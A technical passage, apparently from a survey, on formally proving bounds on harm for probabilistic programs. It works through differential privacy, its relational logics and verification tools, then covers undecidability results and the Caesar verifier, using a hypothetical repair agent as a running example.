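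Sawant and Stensrud conclude that one should compare expected utilities instead, which cannot produce such a cycle. A less drastic response is to keep one fixed default, so that each option has a single amount of counterfactual harm. It also helps to weigh the size of each loss. If every switch brings at least as much expected benefit as expected harm, average utility never falls, though some people may still lose with each switch. Anyone worse off than under the first version was harmed by at least one later update, so the share of such people is at most the sum of the shares harmed by each update. Ten updates that each harm at most 1% of people could together leave up to 10% worse off.

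## Differential privacy as a worked case

A limit on harm relative to a default is hard to write down while people disagree about the default. For harm to privacy, they have largely agreed on one. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed in 2006, compares a computation on a database with the same computation on a database in which one person's record is different or missing. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (Sato, 2026) mentions iOS, Google Maps and the United States census as applications. Differential privacy is also the most developed application of quantitative relational logics.

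### The definition, read as a bound on harm

Two databases are *adjacent* if they differ in one person's record. Let $M$ be a program that takes a database and returns a random output, such as a noisy count. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-*differentially private* if, for all adjacent databases $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

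With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one record can make an event at most about 10.5% more likely. An event that is impossible without the record stays impossible with it. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the definition requires the total variation distance between the two output distributions to be at most $\delta$.

The definition is about probabilities, but it also limits expected harm. Let $h$ be a harm function on outputs. The average of a non-negative function is the area under its tail probabilities:

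$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \int_0^\infty \Pr[h > t] \, dt.$$

For each $t$, the outputs with $h > t$ form a set, so the definition applies to it. If $h$ never exceeds a cap $B$, the integral stops at $B$, and integrating both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{M(D)}[h] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{M(D')}[h] + \delta B.$$

When $\delta = 0$, the last term vanishes and no cap is needed. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an expected harm of 0.02 can then rise to at most about 0.0221. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $B = 1000$, it can rise by another 0.001.

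Chatterjee, Goharshady and Źikelić (2026), in *SuperDP*, prove that the converse also holds for $\delta = 0$. A program violates $\varepsilon$-privacy exactly when some non-negative function of the output has an expected value on one database that is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times its expected value on an adjacent one. So $\varepsilon$-privacy limits the ratio of expected harm between adjacent databases for every non-negative harm function, and people don't have to agree on which function is right.

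The harm may also come later, as when an insurer reads a published statistic and raises someone's premium. We can let $h(o)$ be the average harm that follows from publishing $o$. The bound then holds as long as the person's record affects the insurer only through $o$.

However, the bound only limits expected harm relative to what it would be without a person's record. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, premiums may rise for every smoker, including those who took no part. Differential privacy permits this because any one smoker's record made little difference to the finding. If expected harm is 10 without the record, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows it to be at most about 11.05 with the record. For ten people's records together, the factor is $e^{1}$, or about 2.7.

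As with total variation distance, even a tiny $\delta$ can matter when harm is large. A program that publishes the whole database with probability $10^{-6}$, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

### Laplace noise and randomised response

The standard way to publish a count privately is to add *Laplace noise*. In the whole-number version that Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses, the noise equals $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$. One record changes a count by at most 1. If the true counts are $q$ and $q'$, the probabilities of publishing $o$ have the ratio

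$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon |o - q|}}{e^{-\varepsilon |o - q'|}} = e^{\varepsilon (|o - q'| - |o - q|)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon |q - q'|} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Summing over the outputs in a set gives $\varepsilon$-privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the published count is off by about 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count in the thousands but makes a count of 12 useless.

*Randomised response* protects a single yes-or-no answer, such as a student's answer to whether they have cheated in an exam. The student flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the student flips another coin and answers yes or no according to the result.

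| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has cheated | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Has not cheated | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The procedure gives the true answer with probability 3/4. Within each column the two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly 3, so the procedure is $\varepsilon$-private for $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and for no smaller value. The survey remains useful because, if a share $s$ of students have cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4 + s/2$, and one can solve for $s$.

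Larger private programs can be assembled from parts like these, because privacy costs add up. If one step is $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$-private and the next is $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$-private whatever the first one returned, the two together are $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \delta_1 + \delta_2)$-private. For many steps, addition is wasteful. A thousand steps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ cost 10 by addition, which would allow expected harm to grow 22,000-fold. The *advanced composition theorem*, which Hsu also states, gives

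$$\varepsilon^* = \varepsilon \sqrt{2n \ln(1/\omega)} + n \varepsilon (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

for $n$ steps, at the price of an extra $\omega$ in $\delta$. With $\omega = 10^{-6}$ the thousand steps cost about 1.76, a factor of less than 6.

### Couplings that cost something

Ordinary couplings are not enough to prove that Laplace noise is private. If the true counts are 40 and 41, the two output distributions differ, so no coupling makes the outputs always equal. The logic *apRHL*, introduced in 2012 as an approximate version of pRHL, uses *approximate couplings*, which allow a limited mismatch.

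An approximate coupling consists of two joint distributions over pairs of outcomes, $\mu_L$ and $\mu_R$. The first side of $\mu_L$ follows the first program's output distribution, and the second side of $\mu_R$ follows the second program's. Both assign probability only to pairs that satisfy a chosen relation, such as equality. Finally, for every set $S$ of pairs,

$$\mu_L(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \mu_R(S) + \delta.$$

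For the two noisy counts, let $\mu_L$ assign each pair $(v, v)$ the probability that the first run publishes $v$, and let $\mu_R$ assign it the probability that the second run does. These probabilities differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, so a proof may treat the two noisy counts as equal if it adds 0.1 to the privacy cost. *Fuzzi* (2019), which describes the same rules, states that the distance between the joint distributions matches the definition of privacy cost.

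A statement in apRHL has the form

$$C_1 \sim_{(\varepsilon, \delta)} C_2 : \Phi \Rightarrow \Psi,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are conditions that are true or false of a pair of states. It is valid if, from any two starting states that satisfy $\Phi$, the outputs have an approximate coupling for $\Psi$ with cost $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. Privacy is the case where both programs are the same, $\Phi$ says that their databases are adjacent, and $\Psi$ says that their outputs are equal. The sequence rule adds costs, and the loop rule multiplies the cost of one pass by the maximum number of passes. Numbers enter only at the random draws. Everything in between is ordinary reasoning about two runs.

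*Approximate Relational Hoare Logic for Continuous Random Samplings* (2016) extends apRHL to noise that can take any real value. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) merges the two runs into a single program whose specification includes the privacy budget, so existing tools for Hoare logic can check it without a special logic.

### Why randomised response needs another logic

Randomised response is private and takes four lines of code, but, as Avanzini and colleagues point out, apRHL cannot prove it.

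Randomised response is difficult because both runs flip the same fair coins, and the secret affects only what the program does with the result. With Laplace noise, the runs draw from distributions with different centres, and the proof accounts for the difference at the draw. Two coin flips have four equally likely outcomes. Three of them lead to "yes" if the student has cheated, and only one does if the student has not. apRHL can match coin flips one to one, but no such matching pairs three outcomes with one. We could replace the procedure with a single draw that returns "yes" with probability 3/4 or 1/4, but we would then have to prove separately that this draw describes the program.

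The logic eRHL has no such trouble, because its assertions are numbers. Take a possible answer $z$, and let the post-expectation be

$$[\text{out}_1 = z] + 3 \cdot [\text{out}_2 \ne z]$$

with pre-expectation 3. This says that $\Pr[\text{out}_1 = z] + 3(1 - \Pr[\text{out}_2 = z]) \le 3$, which rearranges to $\Pr[\text{out}_1 = z] \le 3 \Pr[\text{out}_2 = z]$.

Suppose the student cheated in the first run but not the second, and $z$ is "yes". The rules for stepping through one program at a time turn $[\text{out}_1 = z]$ into $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$ and $3 \cdot [\text{out}_2 \ne z]$ into $3 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac94$, which sum to 3. The other cases give 3 or 1, so the procedure is private with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$.

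According to Avanzini and colleagues, apRHL also cannot handle *subsampling*. Suppose a program first keeps each record with probability $q$ and then runs an $\varepsilon$-private analysis on the records it kept. If a person's record is in the database, the analysis uses it with probability $q$, so an event that had probability $a$ without the record now has probability at most $(1-q)a + q e^{\varepsilon} a$. The probability grows by a factor of at most $1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$, which is only 1.02 for $e^\varepsilon = 3$ and $q = 1/100$. As in randomised response, the improvement comes from averaging over different paths through the program, which cannot be expressed by assigning a fixed privacy loss to each draw.

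### The sparse vector technique

Suppose an operator publishes information about daily outages and wants to announce the first day on which more than 100 customers lost service. Publishing a noisy count for every day would be private, but the cost would grow with the number of days. The *sparse vector technique* has a fixed cost $\varepsilon$, however many days pass before the announcement:

1. Add Laplace noise with parameter $\varepsilon/2$ to the threshold, once.
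2. For each day, add fresh Laplace noise with parameter $\varepsilon/4$ to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, publish "below" and go on to the next day. Otherwise publish "above" and stop.

Small changes to this procedure destroy its privacy, and several people published such changes by mistake. Min Lyu, Dong Su and Ninghui Li went through the versions in circulation in 2017 and found four that lacked the privacy their authors had claimed:

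- A 2014 version by Ben Stoddard and colleagues adds noise to the threshold but not to the counts. Suppose the counts on two days are 0 and 1 in one database, and 1 and 0 in an adjacent one. The output "below, above" is possible for the first database, when the noisy threshold is 1. For the second it would need a threshold that is both above 1 and at most 0. The output is impossible there, so no $\varepsilon$ is large enough.
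- Aaron Roth's lecture notes from 2011 publish the noisy count itself in place of "above". That number puts an upper limit on the noisy threshold, and every earlier "below" then reveals a little more. The privacy loss has no limit as the number of days grows.
- A 2015 version by Rui Chen and colleagues never stops, however many times it has published "above". Its privacy loss has no limit either.
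- Jaewoo Lee and Chris Clifton's version from 2014 stops after $c$ "above" answers but does not increase the noise to allow for them. It is private, but at $(1 + 6c)/4$ times the intended $\varepsilon$. For $c = 50$ this is about 75 times.

The composition theorems are too weak to prove the correct version, because they add privacy loss for every day. The proof needs two more approximate couplings for Laplace noise, which *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) builds into an extension of apRHL. One gives both runs the same noise, so the noisy values differ by exactly as much as the true ones, and it adds no privacy loss. The other makes the second run's noisy value exactly 1 higher than the first run's. It adds a privacy loss of at most twice the noise parameter if the true values are at most 1 apart, and of the parameter once if they are equal.

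The proof also handles one output at a time. For each day $i$, it is enough to show, at cost $\varepsilon$, that if the first run stops on day $i$ then so does the second. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) calls this pointwise rule the key to proofs beyond the standard composition theorems. With it, the argument is short:

| Draw | Coupling | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Second run 1 higher | $\varepsilon/2$ |
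| Counts before day $i$ | Same noise | 0 |
| Count on day $i$ | Second run 1 higher | at most $2 \cdot \varepsilon/4 = \varepsilon/2$ |

Before day $i$, the second run's noisy count is at most 1 higher than the first run's, while its threshold is exactly 1 higher, so a count below the threshold in the first run is also below it in the second. On day $i$, both the count and the threshold are exactly 1 higher in the second run, so a count that reaches the threshold in the first run also reaches it in the second. The total privacy loss is $\varepsilon$.

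Hsu's thesis contains what Hsu describes as the first formalised proofs for this algorithm and for *Report-noisy-max*. The latter adds noise with parameter $\varepsilon/2$ to each of $N$ query answers and publishes the position of the largest. The proofs are written by hand using the rules of apRHL, though prototype tools can check versions of them.

Earlier versions of Report-noisy-max also published the largest noisy answer. Hsu notes that the privacy proofs for these versions contained subtle errors, and that the coupling proof fails immediately for them because it makes the winning noisy answers differ by 1 when they would have to be equal. These versions are not $\varepsilon$-differentially private for three or more queries. If every true answer is 1 lower in the adjacent database, a very low published maximum is more likely there by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ for each query. For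 $N$ queries the factor is $e^{N\varepsilon/2}$, which exceeds the allowed $e^{\varepsilon}$ when $N$ is at least 3.

### Tools that prove or refute privacy

The first tools automated all or part of the search for such couplings. In LightDP (2017), the programmer states how the noise in one run should shift so that the other run gives the same output. The tool then produces an ordinary program with a variable that tracks the privacy loss, which a standard verifier can check. ShadowDP (2019) extended this approach to Report-noisy-max. CheckDP (2020) searches for the shifts automatically, and if none works, it searches for a counterexample.

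None of these tools handles Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and is the usual choice in machine learning. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) presents DiPApprox, a tool that does. It takes programs without loops and with finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and computes the probability of each output to any desired precision.

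This settles the question for every $\delta$ except where the privacy inequality holds with equality, which no finite precision can confirm. For two databases, the tool avoids checking every set of outputs by summing $\Pr[M(D) = o] - e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') = o]$ over all outputs $o$ where this is positive and comparing the sum with $\delta$. The worst harm function with cap $B$ assigns $B$ to these outputs and 0 to the rest.

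Bhusal and colleagues tested the tool on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, on variants of sparse vector, Report-noisy-max and two related algorithms. For sparse vector with Gaussian noise and counts of 0 or 1:

| Number of counts | One pair of databases | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| 5 | 7.9 s | 76.7 s |
| 25 | 441.3 s | out of memory |

Insecure variants with up to six counts took one or two seconds to refute. The guarantee proved for the correct version, with $\varepsilon = 1.24$ and $\delta = 0.01$, is a weak bound on harm. If harm is capped at 1,000 units, it allows one record to more than triple the expected harm and add another 10 units.

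Chatterjee and colleagues' tool, SuperDP, only looks for violations. It searches for two adjacent inputs and a non-negative function $f$ of the output, together with a lower bound on the expected value of $f$ for one input and an upper bound for the other. If the lower bound is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times the upper bound, the program is not $\varepsilon$-private. The upper bound comes from the same kind of supermartingale argument as an upper bound on expected harm, and the lower bound comes from the counterpart of that argument for lower bounds.

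In one example, a program adds Laplace noise to a number, and SuperDP finds a function close to a multiple of the output's fourth power. The function's expected value is about 22,093 if the number is 1.5 and 54,402 if it is 2.5. The ratio is 2.46, which rules out any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.9 (the true $\varepsilon$ is 1).

Chatterjee and colleagues compared SuperDP with CheckDP and StatDP on 15 programs, with a limit of five minutes each. StatDP runs a program many times and applies statistical tests. This table gives the largest $\varepsilon$ that each tool reported refuting for seven of the programs, and a reported value above the true value is an error.

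| Program | Smallest true $\varepsilon$ | SuperDP | CheckDP | StatDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0.9 (0.3 s) | 0.9 (0.4 s) | timeout |
| SmartSum | 2 | 1.9 (131.1 s) | 1.9 (1.5 s) | timeout |
| Report-noisy-max | 1 | timeout | 0.9 (13.7 s) | 0.9 (12.4 s) |
| Sparse vector | 1 | timeout | 0.9 (60.1 s) | 0.9 (52 s) |
| Randomised response | 1.10 | 1 (0.7 s) | over 15 (0.9 s), wrong | 1 (1.9 s) |
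| Geometric noise | 0.69 | 0.6 (0.7 s) | failed | 1.3 (17.8 s), wrong |
| Rare leak | none | over 15 (0.1 s) | failed | failed |

SuperDP succeeded on 13 of the 15 programs. It timed out on sparse vector and report-noisy-max because both branch on whether a noisy value exceeds another number, and its polynomial formulas describe that probability poorly. CheckDP's error on randomised response probably has the same cause as apRHL's failure, since no shift of the noise makes the two runs agree. Chatterjee and colleagues trace the error to a bug in the step that confirms counterexamples.

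The "rare leak" program returns 0 with probability at least 0.999999 on every input, and its occasional other output reveals the secret. A tester would need about a million runs to see the leak once, whereas SuperDP detects it in a tenth of a second by analyzing the program's text.

### Machine-checked libraries

A proof about Laplace noise assumes that the computer produces exact Laplace noise. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not, because it can represent only some real numbers. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that a standard implementation could produce certain outputs from one database and not from an adjacent one, so the last digits of a noisy answer could reveal which database it came from.

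SampCert, a library by Jean-Baptiste Tristan and colleagues for the Lean proof assistant, closes this gap. It contains machine-checked proofs of privacy for whole-number versions of Laplace and Gaussian noise, and verified programs that generate the noise. Amazon Web Services runs these verified programs in its differential privacy products.

Sato's library, for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, covers noise that can take any real value. An earlier version included Laplace noise and Report-noisy-max. The draft of October 2026 adds Gaussian noise and *Rényi differential privacy*, which replaces the worst-case ratio of probabilities with a kind of average. For an output $o$, let $r(o)$ be its probability density on one database $D$ divided by its density on an adjacent database $D'$. For a number $\alpha > 1$, the definition requires

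$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim M(D')}\big[\, r(o)^{\alpha} \,\big] \;\le\; e^{(\alpha - 1)\rho}.$$

This suits Gaussian noise because the average is finite even though the ratio $r(o)$ has no upper limit, which means no $\varepsilon$ works with $\delta = 0$. For two true answers that differ by 1 and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies the inequality is $\alpha / 2\sigma^2$. The values of $\rho$ add up over several steps, and the total can then be converted to $\varepsilon = \rho + \ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha - 1)$ for any $\delta$. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the best choice of $\alpha$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.53$ for one published answer and 5.8 for a hundred. Adding the $\varepsilon$ of each of the hundred answers would give 53.

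Rényi privacy also bounds the probability of harm directly. If a harmful event has probability $p$ on one database, then by Hölder's inequality its probability on an adjacent one is at most $(e^{\rho} p)^{(\alpha - 1)/\alpha}$. For a single answer with $\sigma = 10$ and $p = 0.02$, the best $\alpha$ is 28, which gives a bound of about 0.026. Converting to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ first gives a looser bound of 0.034.

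Sato's largest example is a version of gradient descent that limits the influence of each training example and adds Gaussian noise, a standard way of training a model on private data. The checked bound is rough and, as Sato says, probably not tight. The best-known hand analyses give tighter bounds because they make fuller use of random subsampling, but Sato has not yet been able to formalise them. Checking also takes considerable work. Two approximation results about the quantity in the definition took about 4,800 lines of proof.

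### Why privacy suited proof

Sparse vector is ten lines long, and most of the other programs in these tests are about as short. They also contain all the randomness that matters. The designer chose the noise and knows its exact distribution, and the definition of differential privacy covers every database and any later use of the output, so the proof needs no model of the world outside the program. The repair agent's program is just as short, but its 1/100 chance of harm is a claim about servers, which analyzing the agent's code cannot establish. If an agent's policy is a large neural network, its program is also long.

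Agreement on the definition also let researchers reuse each other's test programs, compare tools on them, and recognise when a version of sparse vector was wrong. They still disagree about what value of $\varepsilon$ is acceptable and whether adjacent databases should differ in everything about a person or in a single event, but these are choices of a parameter. A specification of AI harm needs a harm function and a default before there is anything to prove, and neither has a standard form.

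AI harm shares in part differential privacy's advantage of composition. The sequence rule for expected harm also lets people verify a system in pieces, but each piece has to pass on a whole function of the state. A differentially private step needs only the two numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which hold whatever the earlier steps returned.

A similar bound holds for two policies whose action probabilities are close. Suppose the old repair agent chooses between restarting and reinstalling with probability 0.5 each, and the new one with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. No choice is more than 1.02 times as likely as before. Over at most ten choices, no sequence of events is more than $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$ times as likely, so expected harm rises by at most 22%. This holds for every harm function and every environment, even one that reacts to the agent's choices, as long as it reacts to both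 versions in the same way. The argument fails if the new version takes an action the old one never would, because the factor is then infinite.

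## What can be proved in principle and by machine

The proofs so far were short enough to find and check by hand. For larger programs, a computer has to do most of this work. Some limits on what it can do apply to every possible tool, and others only to current tools.

### A formula for every answer

In the wp rules, an expectation can be any function from states to numbers. A computer can only work with functions that have a formula, and most functions have none. This could stop a calculation partway, because the sequence rule needs a formula for every intermediate result.

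Batz and colleagues showed in 2020 that a small set of formulas is enough for programs without nondeterminism whose variables hold non-negative fractions. It contains

- arithmetic expressions that use addition, multiplication and subtraction cut off at zero,
- any formula multiplied by a condition $[G]$ or by an arithmetic expression,
- sums of formulas, and
- the supremum or infimum of a formula over all values of a variable.

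The repair agent's invariant, $\text{harm} + 0.02 \cdot [\text{done} = 0]$, needs no supremum or infimum. These two operations are the counterparts of "there is" and "for all" in ordinary logic. They can also produce numbers that no variable can hold. For example, the supremum of $[x \cdot x < 2] \cdot x$ over all fractions $x$ is $\sqrt 2$.

The theorem is that if $f$ has a formula of this kind, so does $\mathrm{wp}(C, f)$, for every program $C$. For programs without loops, this follows directly from the wp rules, which only substitute, add and multiply. Loops are much harder to handle, because one finite formula has to cover infinitely many runs. Batz and colleagues encode sequences as single numbers, a technique that goes back to Kurt Gödel, and describe each real number by the fractions below it.

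The theorem makes the wp calculus *relatively complete*. To prove that $\mathrm{wp}(C, f) \le g$, we can take the formula $h$ that the theorem provides for the left-hand side and prove $h \le g$, an inequality between two formulas with no program in it. The calculus is complete relative to our ability to settle such inequalities. Stephen Cook proved a similar theorem for Hoare logic in 1978, where the remaining step is to prove an implication between two formulas of arithmetic.

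For a loop, $h$ is itself a quantitative invariant, because $\Phi$ leaves it unchanged. Every true upper bound therefore has an invariant that can be written as a formula, but the theorem does not provide a useful one. For the repair agent, the construction would produce a long formula that encodes the agent's runs and adds up their harm, rather than $\text{harm} + 0.02 \cdot [\text{pending}]$. Showing that the long formula equals 0.02 at the start would mean solving the original problem. The completeness theorem for eRHL has the same limitation.

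### Why no algorithm can settle every bound

No algorithm can decide the remaining inequality for every program. Suppose a program $Q$ makes no random choices and does not use the variable `harm`, and we add the line `harm := 1` at the end. If `harm` starts at 0, the expected final harm is 1 if $Q$ stops and 0 if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always decide whether expected harm is at most 1/2 could therefore decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

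Random choices make the problem harder still. Kaminski and Katoen worked out how much harder in *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost–Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) and *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (2015), and Kaminski gives the full proofs. One of the constructions draws a whole number $i$ with probability $1/2^{i+1}$ and then runs $Q$ on the $i$-th of its possible inputs. With `harm := 1` again added at the end, the expected harm is exactly 1 if $Q$ stops on every input, and less than 1 if it runs forever on even one. This single expected value therefore depends on the answers to infinitely many halting questions. The same program stops with probability 1 only if $Q$ stops on every input, so almost-sure termination is just as hard to decide.

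Unrolling can prove lower bounds on expected harm but not upper bounds. It adds up the harm from runs that finish within a given number of steps, so the sum approaches the expected harm from below. For the repair agent, the sum passes 0.0199 once we allow eleven attempts, which proves that the expected harm is more than 0.0199. Every true statement of the form "more than $q$" can be proved this way. But no finite sum proves that the expected harm is less than 0.021, because longer runs could still add more harm.

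Knowing that the program stops does not help. Another of Kaminski's programs stops with probability 1 whatever $Q$ is. It draws $i$ as before and a second number $k$ in the same way. If $Q$ stops on input $i$ after exactly $k$ steps, the program does $2^{k+1}$ units of harm, and otherwise it does none. Each input on which $Q$ stops adds as much to the expected harm as before, but the harm now occurs only if the program draws the right $k$, which has probability $1/2^{k+1}$. However far we unroll this program, we may not yet have reached a rarer run that does more harm.

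The table shows how hard it is to decide various statements about a program run from a given starting state. The last column places each statement in the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks undecidable problems by the "there is" and "for all" quantifiers needed to state them.

| Statement | Can an algorithm confirm it whenever it is true? | Can an algorithm refute it whenever it is false? | Level |
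|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm is more than $q$ | yes | no | $\Sigma_1$ |
| Expected harm is at most $q$ | no | yes | $\Pi_1$ |
| Expected harm is less than $q$ | no | no | $\Sigma_2$ |
| Expected harm is at least $q$ | no | no | $\Pi_2$ |
| Expected harm is exactly $q$ | no | no | $\Pi_2$ |
| The program stops with probability 1 | no | no | $\Pi_2$ |
| The expected running time is finite | no | no | $\Sigma_2$ |

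"More than $q$" is at level 1 because it means *there is* a stage of the unrolling at which the sum exceeds $q$. "Less than $q$" is at level 2 because it means *there is* a margin such that, *for all* stages, the sum stays below $q$ by at least that margin. Even a device that answered every halting question correctly could not decide every statement at level 2.

Some programs have an expected harm that no algorithm can compute to any desired precision. One such program draws $i$ as before, runs the $i$-th program in a list of all programs without input, and sets `harm` to 1 if that program stops. The binary digits of the expected harm show which programs stop. Unrolling still gives better and better lower bounds, but we can't tell how far they are from the true value. Kaminski and Katoen pointed out in 2014 that if upper bounds could be listed in the same way as lower bounds, we could close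 in on every expected value from both sides.

A safety specification usually has the form "at most $b$". If it is false, unrolling will eventually show this, but if it is true, there may be no way to confirm it. An invariant helps because it replaces the infinitely many stages of unrolling with a single pass through the loop. But no method can confirm every correct invariant. If one could, a computer could test all formulas one by one and eventually confirm every true upper bound, which the table rules out. If a tool handles only formulas for which the test always gives an answer, some true bounds will have no invariant that it accepts.

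Kaminski found it puzzling that upper bounds are harder to decide than lower bounds but easier to prove. This is partly because the hardness results are about strict bounds ("less than" and "more than"), while the proof rules are about non-strict ones ("at most" and "at least"). Non-strict upper bounds are easier to decide than non-strict lower bounds, at level 1 rather than level 2. They stay at level 1 even when they must hold for all starting states, because they only require the sum to be no higher than the bound at every stage from every starting state. This contradicts Kaminski's conjecture that upper bounds would remain harder in that case.

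### From a program to a solver's query

Caesar, an open-source verifier that has been in development for five years, automates the checking of invariants. The main example in *Caesar*, the paper that describes it, is a protocol for sending a file over a channel that loses 1% of transmissions. The sender tries each packet up to `maxTries` times and then gives up on the whole file. In simplified form:

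```
sent := 0; fail := 0
while sent < packets and fail < maxTries:
    with probability 0.99: sent := sent + 1; fail := 0
    otherwise: fail := fail + 1
```

The sender gives up on a packet if every try fails, which has probability $0.01^{\text{maxTries}}$. The claim is therefore that the transfer fails with probability at most

$$1 - (1 - 0.01^{\text{maxTries}})^{\text{packets}}.$$

With 2 tries and 10 packets, this is about 0.001. The post-expectation is $[\text{fail} = \text{maxTries}]$, and the claimed bound is the pre-expectation. The user also has to supply an invariant for the loop. One that works while the loop is running is

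$$1 - (1 - 0.01^{\text{maxTries} - \text{fail}}) \cdot (1 - 0.01^{\text{maxTries}})^{\text{packets} - \text{sent} - 1}.$$

The first bracket is the probability that the current packet gets through in its remaining tries, and the second factor is the probability that all later packets get through. One pass through the loop leaves the formula's average value unchanged.

Caesar translates such a proof into a logical formula with arithmetic and passes it to Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide whether such a formula has a solution.

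1. The user writes the program, the bound and the invariant in a language called HeyVL. Its core has no loops, so Caesar replaces the loop with statements that express the test for an invariant.
2. Caesar works backwards through these statements, much as the wp rules do. The result is an inequality in HeyLo, a logic that extends the formulas of Batz and colleagues.
3. Caesar simplifies the inequality. It drops cases whose conditions contradict each other, and removes suprema and infima where it can.
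4. Z3 has no built-in type for "a non-negative number or infinity", so Caesar represents each such value by a number and a flag for infinity. It then asks Z3 for a state in which the inequality fails.

If there is no such state, the bound holds. If Z3 finds one, it is a counterexample to the inequality, and sometimes Z3 gives up without an answer. For the repair agent, the question is essentially whether there is a value of `harm` with

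$$\text{harm} + 0.01 + 0.01 > \text{harm} + 0.02.$$

The inequality has no solution, so the bound of 0.02 holds. With a reserve of 0.015, the inequality becomes $\text{harm} + 0.0175 > \text{harm} + 0.015$, which `harm = 0` satisfies, so that bound fails.

This check always gives an answer for problems like the repair agent, where the program and all the expectations are linear, meaning that they never multiply two variables together. The transmission protocol's invariant is not linear, because it has variables in the exponent. Caesar lets users define functions such as powers through axioms, but Z3 may then fail to reach an answer.

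For linear problems, the check is also decidable with a stronger rule called *k-induction*. In the version of the repair agent with reward statements, for example, a user might claim that the remaining harm is at most 0.02 in every state. This is true, but it fails the ordinary test because the bound is also 0.02 for finished repairs, so a pass from a pending repair gives 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. With k-induction, Caesar first applies $\Phi$ to the claimed bound and keeps the smaller of the old and new values in each state. This lowers the bound for finished repairs to 0, so the next pass from a pending repair gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the proof succeeds.

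Applying this step more times proves more true bounds, but not all of them. An earlier example raised the value of the repair agent's invariant from 1.02 to 6 in the states with a pending repair and one unit of harm. That bound is true, but k-induction never proves it, because each step brings the 6 closer to 1.02 without reaching it, and the bound has no slack in the starting state.

An invariant *over-approximates*, meaning that the value Caesar computes with it is at least the true expected value. (One sentence in *Caesar* reverses this, but a footnote defines the term correctly.) To refute an upper bound, a user has to choose a rule that *under-approximates*, such as unrolling. Caesar warns about unsound combinations, such as using an ordinary invariant to prove a lower bound on wp.

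Caesar can also translate many programs into Markov decision processes and pass them to the model checker Storm, which needs no invariant if there are finitely many states. This works for the transmission protocol with, say, 2 tries and 10 packets. The proof with an invariant covers every number of tries and packets.

### Learning from failed and successful proofs

When a proof fails, Z3 returns a state but doesn't identify the line of the program that is responsible. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) adds a component to Caesar that removes statements from a program and checks what remains. In one example, two fair coin flips produce a random number from 0 to 3, and the user claims that the number is 2 or more with probability at most 1/3. The true probability is 1/2. The claim still fails without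 the statement that sets the second coin to 0, so the user can ignore that statement when looking for the error.

The same method can show which assumptions a successful proof relies on. Suppose a network sends each packet along one of two routes with equal probability. One route loses no packets, the other loses 0.05%, and the specification requires at least 99% to arrive. The proof still succeeds without assigning probabilities to the routes. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the network divides its traffic, which is useful to know if the even split was only an estimate.

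A proof can also succeed because the specification is too weak. A program in the same paper should pick one of $n$ items, each with probability $1/n$, but a mistake in it favours later items. With ten items, it picks the last with probability 10% and the first with probability about 4%, and in about 35% of runs it picks nothing. The specification only requires that no item has a probability above $1/n$, so the faulty program passes. Caesar can report that the proof would still succeed if the loop ran only once, which suggests that something is missing from the specification. Similarly, a repair agent that never attempts a repair may satisfy an upper bound on its harm.

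### Larger programs

Caesar's formulas can grow quickly. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (June 2026) illustrates this with a program that goes through a list of $N$ numbers. For each positive number, it flips a fair coin and sets `x` to 0 if the coin lands heads. The expected final value of `x` is its starting value, halved once for every positive number in the list. A formula that treats each combination of positive and non-positive entries as a separate case has $2^N$ cases, which is over a million for a list of 20.

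Most of these cases are duplicates, because only the *number* of positive entries matters. A *decision diagram* avoids the duplication. It is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which different paths can lead to the same node, so after ten questions it needs only eleven nodes, one for each possible count. For a list of 20 numbers, 231 nodes are enough.

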